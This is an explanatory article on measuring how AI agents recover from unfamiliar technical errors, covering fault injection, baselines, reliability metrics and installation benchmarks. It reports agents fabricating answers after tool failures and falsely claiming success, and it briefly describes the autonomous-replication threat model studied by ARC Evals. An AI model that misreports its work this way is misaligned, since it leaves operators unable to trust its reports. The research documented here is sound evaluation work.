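# How well AI agents recover from unfamiliar technical errors without human help, and how this is measured

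## What counts as an unfamiliar technical error, and as recovering from it without help?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions and using the result of each to choose the next. Companies and researchers use agents to install software, configure networks and operate online services. These jobs take many steps, and steps can fail because a server is down, a password has expired or a library has changed since someone wrote the instructions. Recovery means reaching the state the task requires after something has gone wrong, without human help. How well agents recover largely determines how long people can leave them unsupervised. Researchers have tried to measure recovery since 2023, at first by observing how agents handled errors that happened to arise and more recently by causing errors deliberately.

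The language model in an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness (many papers call it a "scaffold"), carries out the actions that text requests. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service. The harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, and the model selects its next action. The full record of the agent's actions and their results is the trajectory.

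In an invented example, a small online shop has an agent put a new version of its website on a server. The agent prepares the new version, then issues a tool call to upload it to the company's registry, the storage service from which the server fetches its software. The call returns "401 Unauthorized: token expired", which means that the token, a kind of password for programs, has run out. No one is alerted or steps in. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) stress in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that such an error reaches the model only as more text in the conversation. The model's response to the error is whatever it writes next, and nothing prevents it from writing "Upload complete" even though the upload failed.

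### Four kinds of error

The right response depends on the error. Woo and colleagues, whose main subject is how the delivery of an error message changes what agents do, sort errors into four kinds. The shop's upload could run into any of them:

| Kind of error | What the registry might return | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | "503 Service Unavailable" (a brief overload) | Repeat the same call |
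| Fixable | "Token expired; use the new token in deploy.env" | Change the call as the message directs |
| Unrecoverable | "Token expired; an administrator must issue a new one" | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | "Upload failed, exit code 1" | Investigate |

These kinds of error are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. An agent can recover from a "token expired" error if it can renew the token, but not if only an administrator can, and it has to investigate to find out which is the case. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test in which retrying never clears a "permission denied" error, but every task can be solved another way. An agent that takes the refusal as final in that test gives up too early. In the shop, giving up might be correct, since the other route could be a colleague's token that the agent has no permission to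 use.

A timeout means only that no answer came in the allowed time, and Woo and colleagues warn that it does not prove the operation failed. An agent that repeats the call may therefore carry out the same operation twice, which is probably harmless when uploading files but might not be when changing the shop's customer database. One failed retry also does not show that an error is permanent. In the test by Kaynar and colleagues, timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on only half of the retries, so the agent has to judge how many attempts are enough.

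All four kinds involve an error message, which makes them explicit failures. In a silent failure, the call appears to succeed but returns wrong content, as when the registry returns "upload successful" after storing half the files. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned half the rows of a table with no warning, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides both explicit and silent failures into transient and permanent ones. If the failure is transient, the agent should retry. If it is permanent, the agent should switch to another tool, or stop gracefully if no other tool will work. The same choice applies to silent failures, but the agent gets no error message and must rely on a clue, such as a negative number of items in stock.

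### The stages of recovery

To recover, an agent has to notice the problem, find its cause, act on it, check that the repair worked and decide when to stop. A final score shows none of these steps. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that a run counts as failed whether the agent never noticed the problem or noticed it but could not get around it, although the two cases need different remedies.

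Agents notice a failure fairly easily when it is explicit. Kraishan tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The shop's agent would very likely react to the 401, but would be much less likely to realise that half the files were missing.

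An agent can see the error message and still misdiagnose the problem. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early study by ARC Evals (now METR), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that agents frequently blamed the wrong cause. Agents would decide that their credentials were invalid when the code had a bug or software was missing. One failed to place a phone call through the online service Twilio because it wrongly concluded that its login did not work. The shop's agent could make the same mistake by requesting a new token when the upload command was reading an old one from the wrong file.

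The agent then has to do something useful about the error. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models set up published research software on empty machines and looked at what each agent did after a command failed. Agents read logs or changed the command after 52.9% of failures in runs that eventually succeeded, compared with 36.3% in runs that did not. In the unsuccessful runs, they more often waited or repeated the same command. Task difficulty may explain some of the gap, since a hard task offers fewer promising things to try.

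Even GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of the five, had trouble checking its work. In 12 of its 25 failed runs, it chose to stop after running a real test of the software, but the test was weaker than the experiment the task called for or tested something else. In the shop example, the agent would load the home page, see it appear and stop without trying the checkout.

Across all five models, the agent itself ended 102 of the 181 failed runs, and in 60 of those its closing summary reported success. Agents also fail by not stopping. One agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a loop, repeating itself instead of trying a new way to find the fault.

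Sometimes an agent is right to stop. If only an administrator can renew an expired token, the best the agent can do is report that clearly. This is not recovery in the strict sense, because the task remains unfinished, and studies differ in how they score it. Zhu and colleagues count a graceful stop as success in tasks that cannot be completed. Kaynar and colleagues class it as "honest failure", separate from correct and fabricated answers. Recovery rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

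### Approximating the unfamiliar

An expired token is a very common error, and a current model's training text almost certainly included many examples of it. This particular registry, with its own commands and settings, might still be new to the model, so unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Outside researchers have no complete list of what a model was trained on, so they rely on proxies for unfamiliarity.

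One way to make a task less familiar is to vary its details. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, wrote 96 network configuration tasks as templates and filled them with different addresses, interfaces and protocol settings to get 480 versions. The goal stays the same, but a memorised configuration no longer fits. The templates draw on vendor manuals, public tutorials and community exercises, so the agent meets new values in a type of problem that may well be in its model's training data. *SE-Bench* (2026) disguises the software as well. It takes 268 functions from NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, and wraps them in a package with a randomly generated name and rewritten documentation. *SE-Bench* tests learning rather than recovery, but the same disguise would work for either.

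Old software can produce a different kind of unfamiliar error. Ten of the 51 tasks from Wang and colleagues use programs released between 2011 and 2018 that nobody has updated since 2020. Five of those ten needed repairs to work with modern systems, compared with three of the 41 newer ones. A model may know the old code well because it has been public for years, but descriptions of how it fails with a compiler released a decade later are probably much harder to find.

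The most direct method is to write tasks and keep them private. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024), now the AI Security Institute, wrote ten private hacking puzzles to be certain that no model had trained on them. Models did about as well on these as on comparable public ones, which suggests that leaked solutions were not inflating the public scores. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, with about 15% public according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes labels that distinguish tasks only METR has seen, tasks with only the problem online, and tasks with both the problem and the solution online.

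None of this helps much if the agent can look up the answer. In an audit of an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the public code change from which the task came, even though the testers had masked its identity. A further 6% copied from other agents' trajectories on a shared machine. The current version allows no network access except the connection to the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding test, also blocks retrieval, but its problems and fixes were public before the tested models existed, so the models may have memorised them in training. Blocking network access also makes a test less realistic. An engineer who saw a strange error from the shop's registry would search the web for it within a minute or so, and a deployed agent could normally do the same.

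### What "without help" excludes

"Without help" means that during the run nobody gives the agent a hint, corrects a command, chooses between its options or supplies a missing token. The agent may use everything it has at the start, including instructions, documentation, accounts and a carefully designed harness.

Recovery can count as unaided even if people supervise the agent. Human overseers monitored all 48 runs in the study by Kinniment and colleagues and occasionally stepped in. They intercepted actions that would have affected the outside world, such as phishing emails, and simulated the results. They worked around faults in the researchers' own tools, once by scrolling a web page so that the agent's typing would land in the right place. They also overrode refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not do the task, they substituted a sentence in which it promised to draw up a plan,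 and let it continue from there. In one run this happened ten times, about 6% of the agent's actions. The substitutions never contained information about how to do the task, and the researchers justified them by saying that they were testing ability, not willingness. Even so, a run with ten such substitutions is not quite the same as one in which the agent carries on alone.

Help can come from software, which makes it harder to define recovery "without help". Woo and colleagues add a sentence to some error messages that tells the agent to retry, change the call or stop, and they note that the resulting scores measure how agents respond to guidance, not unaided diagnosis. Kaynar and colleagues test a second, stronger model that watches the agent and sends corrections. Kraishan gives no such guidance but does instruct agents at the outset to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaves unexpectedly.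 No human takes part in any of these runs, but an agent told to retry doesn't have to diagnose the error, so its success is weaker evidence about recovery than the same success without the instruction.

### Where the question came from

The question comes partly from AI safety research. In 2023, ARC Evals examined how close agents were to what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that they could earn money, buy computing power and install themselves on new machines. The definition also included recognising when a strategy fails and adopting another. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four of the easier tasks, such as finding a password on a computer's disk. No agent set up a language model on a rented server, though one got partway.

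In one run, a Claude agent recovered well from one error but badly missed another. It had to make sure that its own harness would restart after a crash. To test its solution, it tried to shut the harness down and got an error message saying that the command did not exist. It read the message and found a substitute. But it had also guessed wrong about where the harness was stored and never checked, and no message alerted it to the mistake. Worse, the substitute command would have killed the agent itself if its real harness had been running on that machine.

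The UK's AISI found a similar pattern in anonymised models in its May 2024 evaluation update. It sorted tasks by how long a human expert would need. On tasks of under an hour, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, two models succeeded in 20–40% of attempts and a third model in fewer than 10%. On tasks of more than four hours, the two better models never succeeded. They made good plans but then failed to correct early mistakes or test their work enough, and they sometimes treated unfinished subtasks as complete.

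Those models are long obsolete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put success on hour-long software tasks above 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023, and sorting tasks by human working time has since developed into a standard measure called the time horizon. The two early studies provided less information about recovery itself. The researchers reviewed failed runs for whatever errors had happened to occur, so they could not compare how two agents responded to the same failure.

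## How can an experiment show that an agent noticed a failure and recovered from it?

The usual measure of an agent is its pass rate, the share of runs that meet every requirement of the task. But recovery concerns only the runs in which something broke and the agent was otherwise able to do the job, and the pass rate mixes these with all the others. If the online shop's agent publishes the new website correctly in 80 runs out of 100, the registry may have worked perfectly in most of those 80, leaving nothing to recover from. In some of the 20 failed runs, the agent may not have known how to build the website, so it would have failed even if every service had worked.

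One way to identify recoveries is to read the trajectories, mark every error and note whether the agent got past it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. Fixing some of the errors was apparently no better than fixing none. But easy tasks are easier to complete and their errors are probably easier to fix, so it is unclear how much the recovery itself contributed. Also, as in the early studies, no two agents meet the same errors.

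### Causing the failure on purpose

Researchers can cause failures deliberately, a method called fault injection. Engineers have long used it on conventional software, and some companies disrupt their own live services to find weaknesses before customers do. It suits agents well because every tool call passes through the harness, which can return an error in place of the real result. The researchers then know which failure each agent meets and when, and they can run the same task without the failure for comparison.

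Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, from October 2026, is a good example because it measures noticing and recovery separately. Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test in which agents operate simulated services such as a file system, a travel booking site and a trading account. The tasks are short. A simulated user makes about five requests in each, and the reference solutions need about seven tool calls. Each run had either no fault or one of these four:

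| Fault | What the agent gets back | Share of runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message reporting that the call timed out | 99% |
| Missing tool | An error message reporting that the tool is unavailable | 71% |
| Renamed parameter | An error message rejecting part of the call as unknown | 74% |
| Silent corruption | A normal-looking result with wrong content, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing | 97% |

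The fault occurred once per run, usually around the third call. Six models each attempted the 24 tasks twice under each of the five conditions, for 1,440 runs. Another 480 runs tested an extra instruction on two of the models, bringing the total to 1,920.

In 226 of these runs the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the tool that Kraishan had arranged to break. Kraishan sensibly left these runs out of the analysis, but this means the agents' own choices partly determined which runs counted. Kaynar and colleagues, who inject faults into real files, databases and a local web server, kept such runs in. In 118 of their 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never triggered it. One of their faults cuts a result short, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. Their recovery rates are therefore probably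 a little too high.

A fault can also be impossible to overcome, in which case a low score doesn't measure the agent's skill. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) determine in advance whether recovery is possible by building some episodes in which a retry will work, some in which only another tool will, and some in which nothing will. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Tool failures lowered performance in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

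### Comparing the result with a fault-free run

Kraishan's definition of recovery is that the agent ends up where it would have ended up without the fault. The procedure is to run a model on a task with nothing broken and save the final state of the simulated services, $S_c$. The same model then does the task with a fault and produces a final state $S_a$. Each state consists of fields, such as an account balance or the contents of a folder, and the agreement between the two is the share of fields that match:

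$$A(S_a, S_c) = \frac{\text{number of fields in } S_c \text{ with the same value in } S_a}{\text{number of fields in } S_c}$$

The run counts as recovered only if $A = 1$. If the shop's agent got three of the four fields right, $A$ would be 0.75 and the run would not count as recovered, although some other tests would give partial credit. Because each model's reference is its own fault-free run, a model that can't do a task even without a fault isn't penalised for failing to recover on it.

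Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can do the same task differently each time. If the shop's agent labels the new website "2.0" in three runs out of four and "v2" in the rest, two runs would use the same label with a probability of only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, even if nothing went wrong in either.

Kraishan compared fault-free runs with each other and found that they ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. A harmless fault would therefore produce a "recovery rate" of about 63%, and a fault does damage only to the extent that the rate falls below this baseline. The baseline varies by model, from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 41.7% for three other models.

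| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Against the proper baseline, a timeout lowers agreement by fewer than four points, which could easily be chance. Measured against 100% agreement, it would seem to ruin four runs in ten. Silent corruption also produces a small drop that could easily be chance. The same is roughly true of the renamed parameter, although it shows a small effect once the analysis accounts for differences between models. Only the missing tool clearly lowers recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan's explanation is that retrying cannot bring back a missing tool, so the agent has to find another way.

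After the fault occurred, some agents called the same tool at least three times in a row. The share of runs in which this happened ranged from 12.5% for a missing tool to 22.2% for silent corruption. Agents repeated exactly the same call in under 2% of runs, so most of the time they were trying variations.

The 60.4% recovery rate for silent corruption may overstate how often agents recovered, because Kraishan's corruption changes what the agent sees but leaves the underlying data correct. If the agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user, the final state is unaffected and the run can still count as recovered.

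Kaynar and colleagues avoid this by giving each task a known correct answer and grading the agent's final answer. After a fault, the four models they tested answered correctly in 18.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 67.6% (DeepSeek-V4) of runs. They fabricated an answer, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, in 5.5% to 25.9% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, the share of fabricated answers rose to 38.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9%) but fabricated answers more than three times as often, a difference that a recovery rate alone would not show.

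*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) constructs a baseline differently, by pairing each faulted run with a fault-free run that uses the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). It counts recovery only where the fault-free run succeeded. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. The fault was a lost confirmation, in which a service carries out a request but the agent never hears back. The agents succeeded in 39.0% of all faulted runs, and in 46.7% of those whose fault-free partner had succeeded. The second figure measures recovery more fairly because it excludes tasks the models couldn't do anyway. It still doesn't isolate the fault's effect, because the paired runs diverge once the fault occurs, and an agent that succeeded once might have failed on another attempt even without a fault.

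In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copy an agent's run partway through. In one copy the agent continues as before, and in the other it first takes a recovery step, which here means looking again at its surroundings in a simulated household. With the randomness in the model's choices switched off, any difference in outcome comes from that step. The step could turn a failure into a success, but it could also derail a run that would have succeeded. The average effect is the rate of rescues minus the rate of harm, so a gain of three percentage points might mean that the step saved three runs in a hundred and ruined none, or that it saved 20 and ruined 17.

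### Judging whether the agent noticed

The final state doesn't show whether the agent noticed a failure, so Kraishan had a language model judge what the agent wrote. The judge saw one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. It also judged a call from the middle of each fault-free run, to measure how often agents report a problem when there is none.

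This judging produced Kraishan's figures of 91.3% for explicit errors and 58.8% for silent corruption. When the call had succeeded, agents still treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of runs. The figures for the three explicit faults were within half a percentage point of one another, although the faults need quite different repairs. Agents seem to react to the error message. Timeouts and silent corruption are the fairest comparison because they occurred equally early in the run, and the gap between them is still 33 percentage points.

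If agents would have complained about 26.8% of the corrupted results anyway, the corruption itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining cases. This rough correction suggests that the agents were worse at spotting wrong content than the raw 58.8% implies.

How far can the judge be trusted? Kraishan labelled 100 runs by hand without seeing the judge's labels. An early version of the scheme had separate categories for agents that acknowledged a problem and agents that noticed something odd but explained it away, and the judge and Kraishan often disagreed about which was which. On the simpler question of whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, they agreed in 85.9% of the 92 runs that both had labelled. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

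$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from chance, about 55% here. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.69. That is high enough to support a gap of over 30 points, but I would not rely on it for a gap of two or three.

Kaynar and colleagues also found that agents' behaviour is harder to judge reliably than their answers. Two judge models agreed on 67% of 216 runs (kappa 0.58) when sorting them by type of behaviour, such as retry loops or drifting from the goal, and on 94% (kappa 0.91) when comparing the final answer with the known correct one. But grading answers doesn't show whether an agent that answered wrongly ever suspected a problem, so they looked for signs of suspicion in what the agents did. When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most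 once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. However, an agent that rarely repeated a call could still have doubted the data and checked it some other way.

Kraishan's data do not clearly show that noticing a fault helps agents recover from it. Among runs with the same fault, agents that treated the result as a problem had somewhat better odds of recovery than agents that did not, but the link weakened once the analysis also accounted for which model was running. Across all faults, the two groups recovered at almost the same rate (55.6% and 55.7%), but this comparison is misleading because silent corruption is hard to notice and seldom changes the final state. Telling the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected made no measurable difference to noticing or recovery.

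### Do reasoning models do better?

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it acts, and a non-reasoning model. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen pair, where the gap in noticing was 16.6 points. The DeepSeek comparison is also a bit unfair because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness never ran.

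In contrast, when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing, fabricated answers rose by 8.3 points. The two findings may be compatible. Kaynar and colleagues changed one setting and graded the answers, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained models and judged what they said. Under Kraishan's scheme, a reasoning model that spotted a problem and worked around it without mentioning it would count as not noticing. This would fit with reasoning models changing course more often, but three pairs of models are too few to settle the matter.

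They are also old or small models by the standards of late 2026, and the runs were short. Kraishan stopped each run after 15 tool calls, and 27% reached that limit. Newer models probably handle explicit errors better. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool errors into an installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Claude and OpenAI's Sol already completed the cases in which recovery was possible, though the tasks were easy because the prompt supplied the text the agent had to enter. There is less reason to think that silent failures are solved. DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four models that Kaynar and colleagues tested in November 2026, still fabricated an answer in 27.2% of the runs in which they made a tool return partial data.

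### Starting from a failed attempt

An injected fault is a single, isolated problem. Real problems are often messier, and agents cause many of them by leaving files half-edited, installing the wrong software or misjudging the cause of an error. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent software company Letta, describes a test that starts agents in this situation. Letta had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of jobs done by typing commands into a computer. It kept the runs that failed and asked five stronger models to finish the tasks from where those runs ended.

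In the workshop paper *Recovery-Bench*, models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks but 11.2% when they started from gpt-4o-mini's failed attempts. The ranking also changed, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from first to third and GPT-5, which had scored 20.2% from a clean start, rising to first. The paper concludes that recovery is a distinct measure of performance. The change in ranking is stronger evidence for this than the drop in the average, because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are likely to be harder than the rest.

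Letta also varied how much the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Agents did best when they received only the altered machine, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record of those actions. The record of what had already failed seems to have misled these models instead of helping them.

These results are from August 2025, when Claude 4 Sonnet's 34.8% was the best clean-start score of the five. Models have improved a great deal since, and by the end of May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 74.6% on a later version of Terminal-Bench.

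Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, reran 12 of the Recovery-Bench starting points with three GPT-5.6 models, and success was still under 10%. This rate is a poor measure of what the models can do because they did not follow the test's required procedure in 487 of the 864 runs. Their main point is about agreement between runs. With one model, separate sets of runs agreed on the best recovery action 85.4% of the time, but only because every action had failed in both sets. Kraishan's baseline has a similar weakness, since two runs that go wrong in the same way also end in the same state.

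A better update comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, published in October. They collected 198 failed attempts that an earlier agent had submitted as complete. The new agent gets the original request and the earlier agent's work, with no hint that anything is wrong, so it has to notice the failure before it can repair it. Each model also attempts the same tasks from a clean start, which removes the doubt about harder tasks. These are the results on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks:

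| Model | Clean start | Starting from failed work | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 |

The models' ranking changes again, with Qwen-3.8-Flash moving from last to second. The typical inherited attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Agents that failed to finish the work mostly left its faults in place. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same models passed most of those tests when they started from scratch.

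In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash reviewed the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing any files. When given a clean start, the same model had passed all 11 of the failing hidden tests. GPT-6-Sol was better at noticing defects. In 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, it identified the defect and tried to repair it but failed.

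### Succeeding every time

All of these rates are averages over many runs, but someone who has an agent update a website every night needs to know how often it will get through a week or a month without a failure. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k for this, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a person can run several attempts and keep one that passes the tests.

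If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the attempts are independent, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p_i^k$. Over $M$ tasks,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k$$

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or about 58%. The second agent is more dependable overall because it fails only on half the tasks, and its owner could avoid giving it those. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that pass^k must be calculated for each task before averaging. Raising the overall average to the eighth power would give 43% for both agents.

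The true probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate them from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs has an estimated pass^8 of 35%. Computing 0.9⁸ instead would give 43%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^8 on average. The estimate also assumes that runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which combines pass^k with injected faults, warns that real runs often are not. For example, a registry that is down all evening would spoil every run made that evening.

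An agent's average success rate can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it completed just 17.6% of the tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 must have been close to perfect on about half the tasks and much less reliable on the others, because with a 66.5% chance on every task it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row.

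A high pass^k does not prove that an agent recovers well, since the agent may have met no errors. In these business tasks, though, errors caused most of the failures. Averaged across 14 models, 79.9% of failed runs were in a category for agents that didn't get past a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as though the step had worked. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 96.4%.

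## Can agents install and run unfamiliar software from its documentation?

Installing software produces many errors without anyone injecting them. Most projects come with a README, a file that explains how to install and run them, and an agent that has never seen the project has to start there. The README often leaves things out because its author's computer already had much of what the project needs. It also goes out of date. An instruction to install the latest version of a library now fetches a very different version than it did in 2018, and the project may not work with it.

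Agents need more than careful reading, because one fault often hides the next. For example, a build may stop because a compiler is missing, then stop again at an outdated library once the agent has installed the compiler. The agent has to alternate between reading and repairing without knowing how many faults remain, and then decide whether the software really works.

### Research software on an empty machine

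DeployBench, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, has 51 tasks based on research software released between 2008 and 2025. For each task, the agent gets the research paper, the code and a new virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine has none of the required software, and the agent must set it up to run an experiment from the paper. Twenty-five tasks come from AI, 19 from computer systems (such as databases and operating systems) and seven from scientific computing. In 22 tasks, the agent must also get a graphics processor working, starting without drivers. In five tasks, it must build a custom version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Agents may not use Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run, because a ready-made package could spare them most of the setup.

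The agent has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. A hidden verifier then runs a short version of an experiment from the paper, such as training a model for one pass over its data. The verifier first scans the output for common problems, such as crashes and missing libraries, and then checks for the results the experiment should produce. Wang and colleagues wrote an installation script for each of the 51 tasks, and all the scripts passed, so every task is possible.

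GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 47.1%. The other three did much worse, with GPT-5.4-Mini lowest at 7.8%. All five models failed the same 19 tasks, and there was only one task that all five solved.

The 19 tasks that no model solved tended to involve several problems at once. In one, based on a 2014 paper about image generation, agents ended up with the wrong version of a discontinued machine learning library, an outdated copy of a second library and no toolkit for the graphics processor. These 19 tasks involved an average of 3.5 kinds of problem, compared with 2.6 for tasks that some models solved. This fits the idea that faults accumulate, but the comparison is slightly biased because Wang and colleagues counted every kind of problem that appeared in any failed run of a task. The 19 hardest tasks had five failed runs each, while the others averaged fewer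 than three and so had fewer chances to add to the count.

### What agents did after a failed command

After a failed command, agents read logs or changed something more often in successful runs than in failed ones (52.9% vs. 36.3%). They also got stuck in loops less often (41.0% vs. 56.9%), where they kept waiting for a command to finish or kept failing with nearly the same commands.

These are only correlations. Besides the effect of task difficulty, the figures combine five very different models:

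| Model | Pass rate | Failed commands | Inspected or adapted | Looped | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 189 | 90% | 4% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 375 | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 1,748 | 23% | 74% | 1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 192 | 22% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 305 | 73% | 12% | 13% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 1,294 of the 1,525 loops, and most of these were probably not real failures. OpenHands, the harness that all five models used, eventually stops waiting for a slow command while it is still running. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failed command, and counted a loop if the agent then waited again. But waiting is often right, since compiling a large program can take many minutes. An agent can avoid the problem by setting its own time limit, which GPT-5.3-Codex did for every command and Gemini-3.1-Pro did for 2%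 of them. Without Gemini-3.1-Pro, loops fall from 54% of all responses to 22%.

The other models don't fit the pattern well either. GPT-5.4-Mini inspected or adapted more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but passed four tasks, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 24. Wang and colleagues counted inspecting and adapting by searching for commands that open a file or change a setting, which doesn't show whether the agent understood what it read or changed the right thing.

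Their SILT case illustrates the difference. SILT is a data storage system from 2011 whose code no longer compiles on a modern machine. It calls old functions from an encryption library, uses an internal file of the standard C library and depends on data types that a third library, TBB, has since removed. GPT-5.4-Mini read the errors, corrected some file paths and replaced the simpler types. Renaming could not fix the missing TBB types, so it stopped and reported that the setup was only partly complete. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file that recreates the old types using modern equivalents. It also modified eight other files, and the result passed the verifier.

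### Declaring success too early

GPT-5.4-Mini failed to recover in the SILT case, but its report was accurate and a person could have continued from there. Most reports from failed runs were less useful. All five models contributed to the 60 false reports of success:

| Model | Runs the agent ended itself | Of these, passed | Failed but reported as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 |
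| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 17 |

When an agent stopped and reported partial success, the setup was incomplete in 32 of 33 cases. Reports of full success were much less reliable. At most 58 of 118 were true, because agents ended only 59 passing runs themselves and reported partial success in one of those. At most 80% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports of full success were true, and at most 15% of GPT-5.4-Mini's.

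Agents sometimes made the opposite mistake and kept working after they had met the verifier's requirements. GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time in 16 runs, but in seven of them the machine passed verification.

Agents usually tested the software before falsely reporting success. The three strongest models ran a real but inadequate test before all 32 of their false reports. In a typical case, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the library for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training a small number of added parameters. It built a toy model with the library, ran it without errors and reported success. The verifier ran a shorter version of the paper's own experiment, adapting a real language model with 64 training examples and three training steps. The experiment crashed because the huggingface_hub library, which the toy model hadn't needed, was missing.

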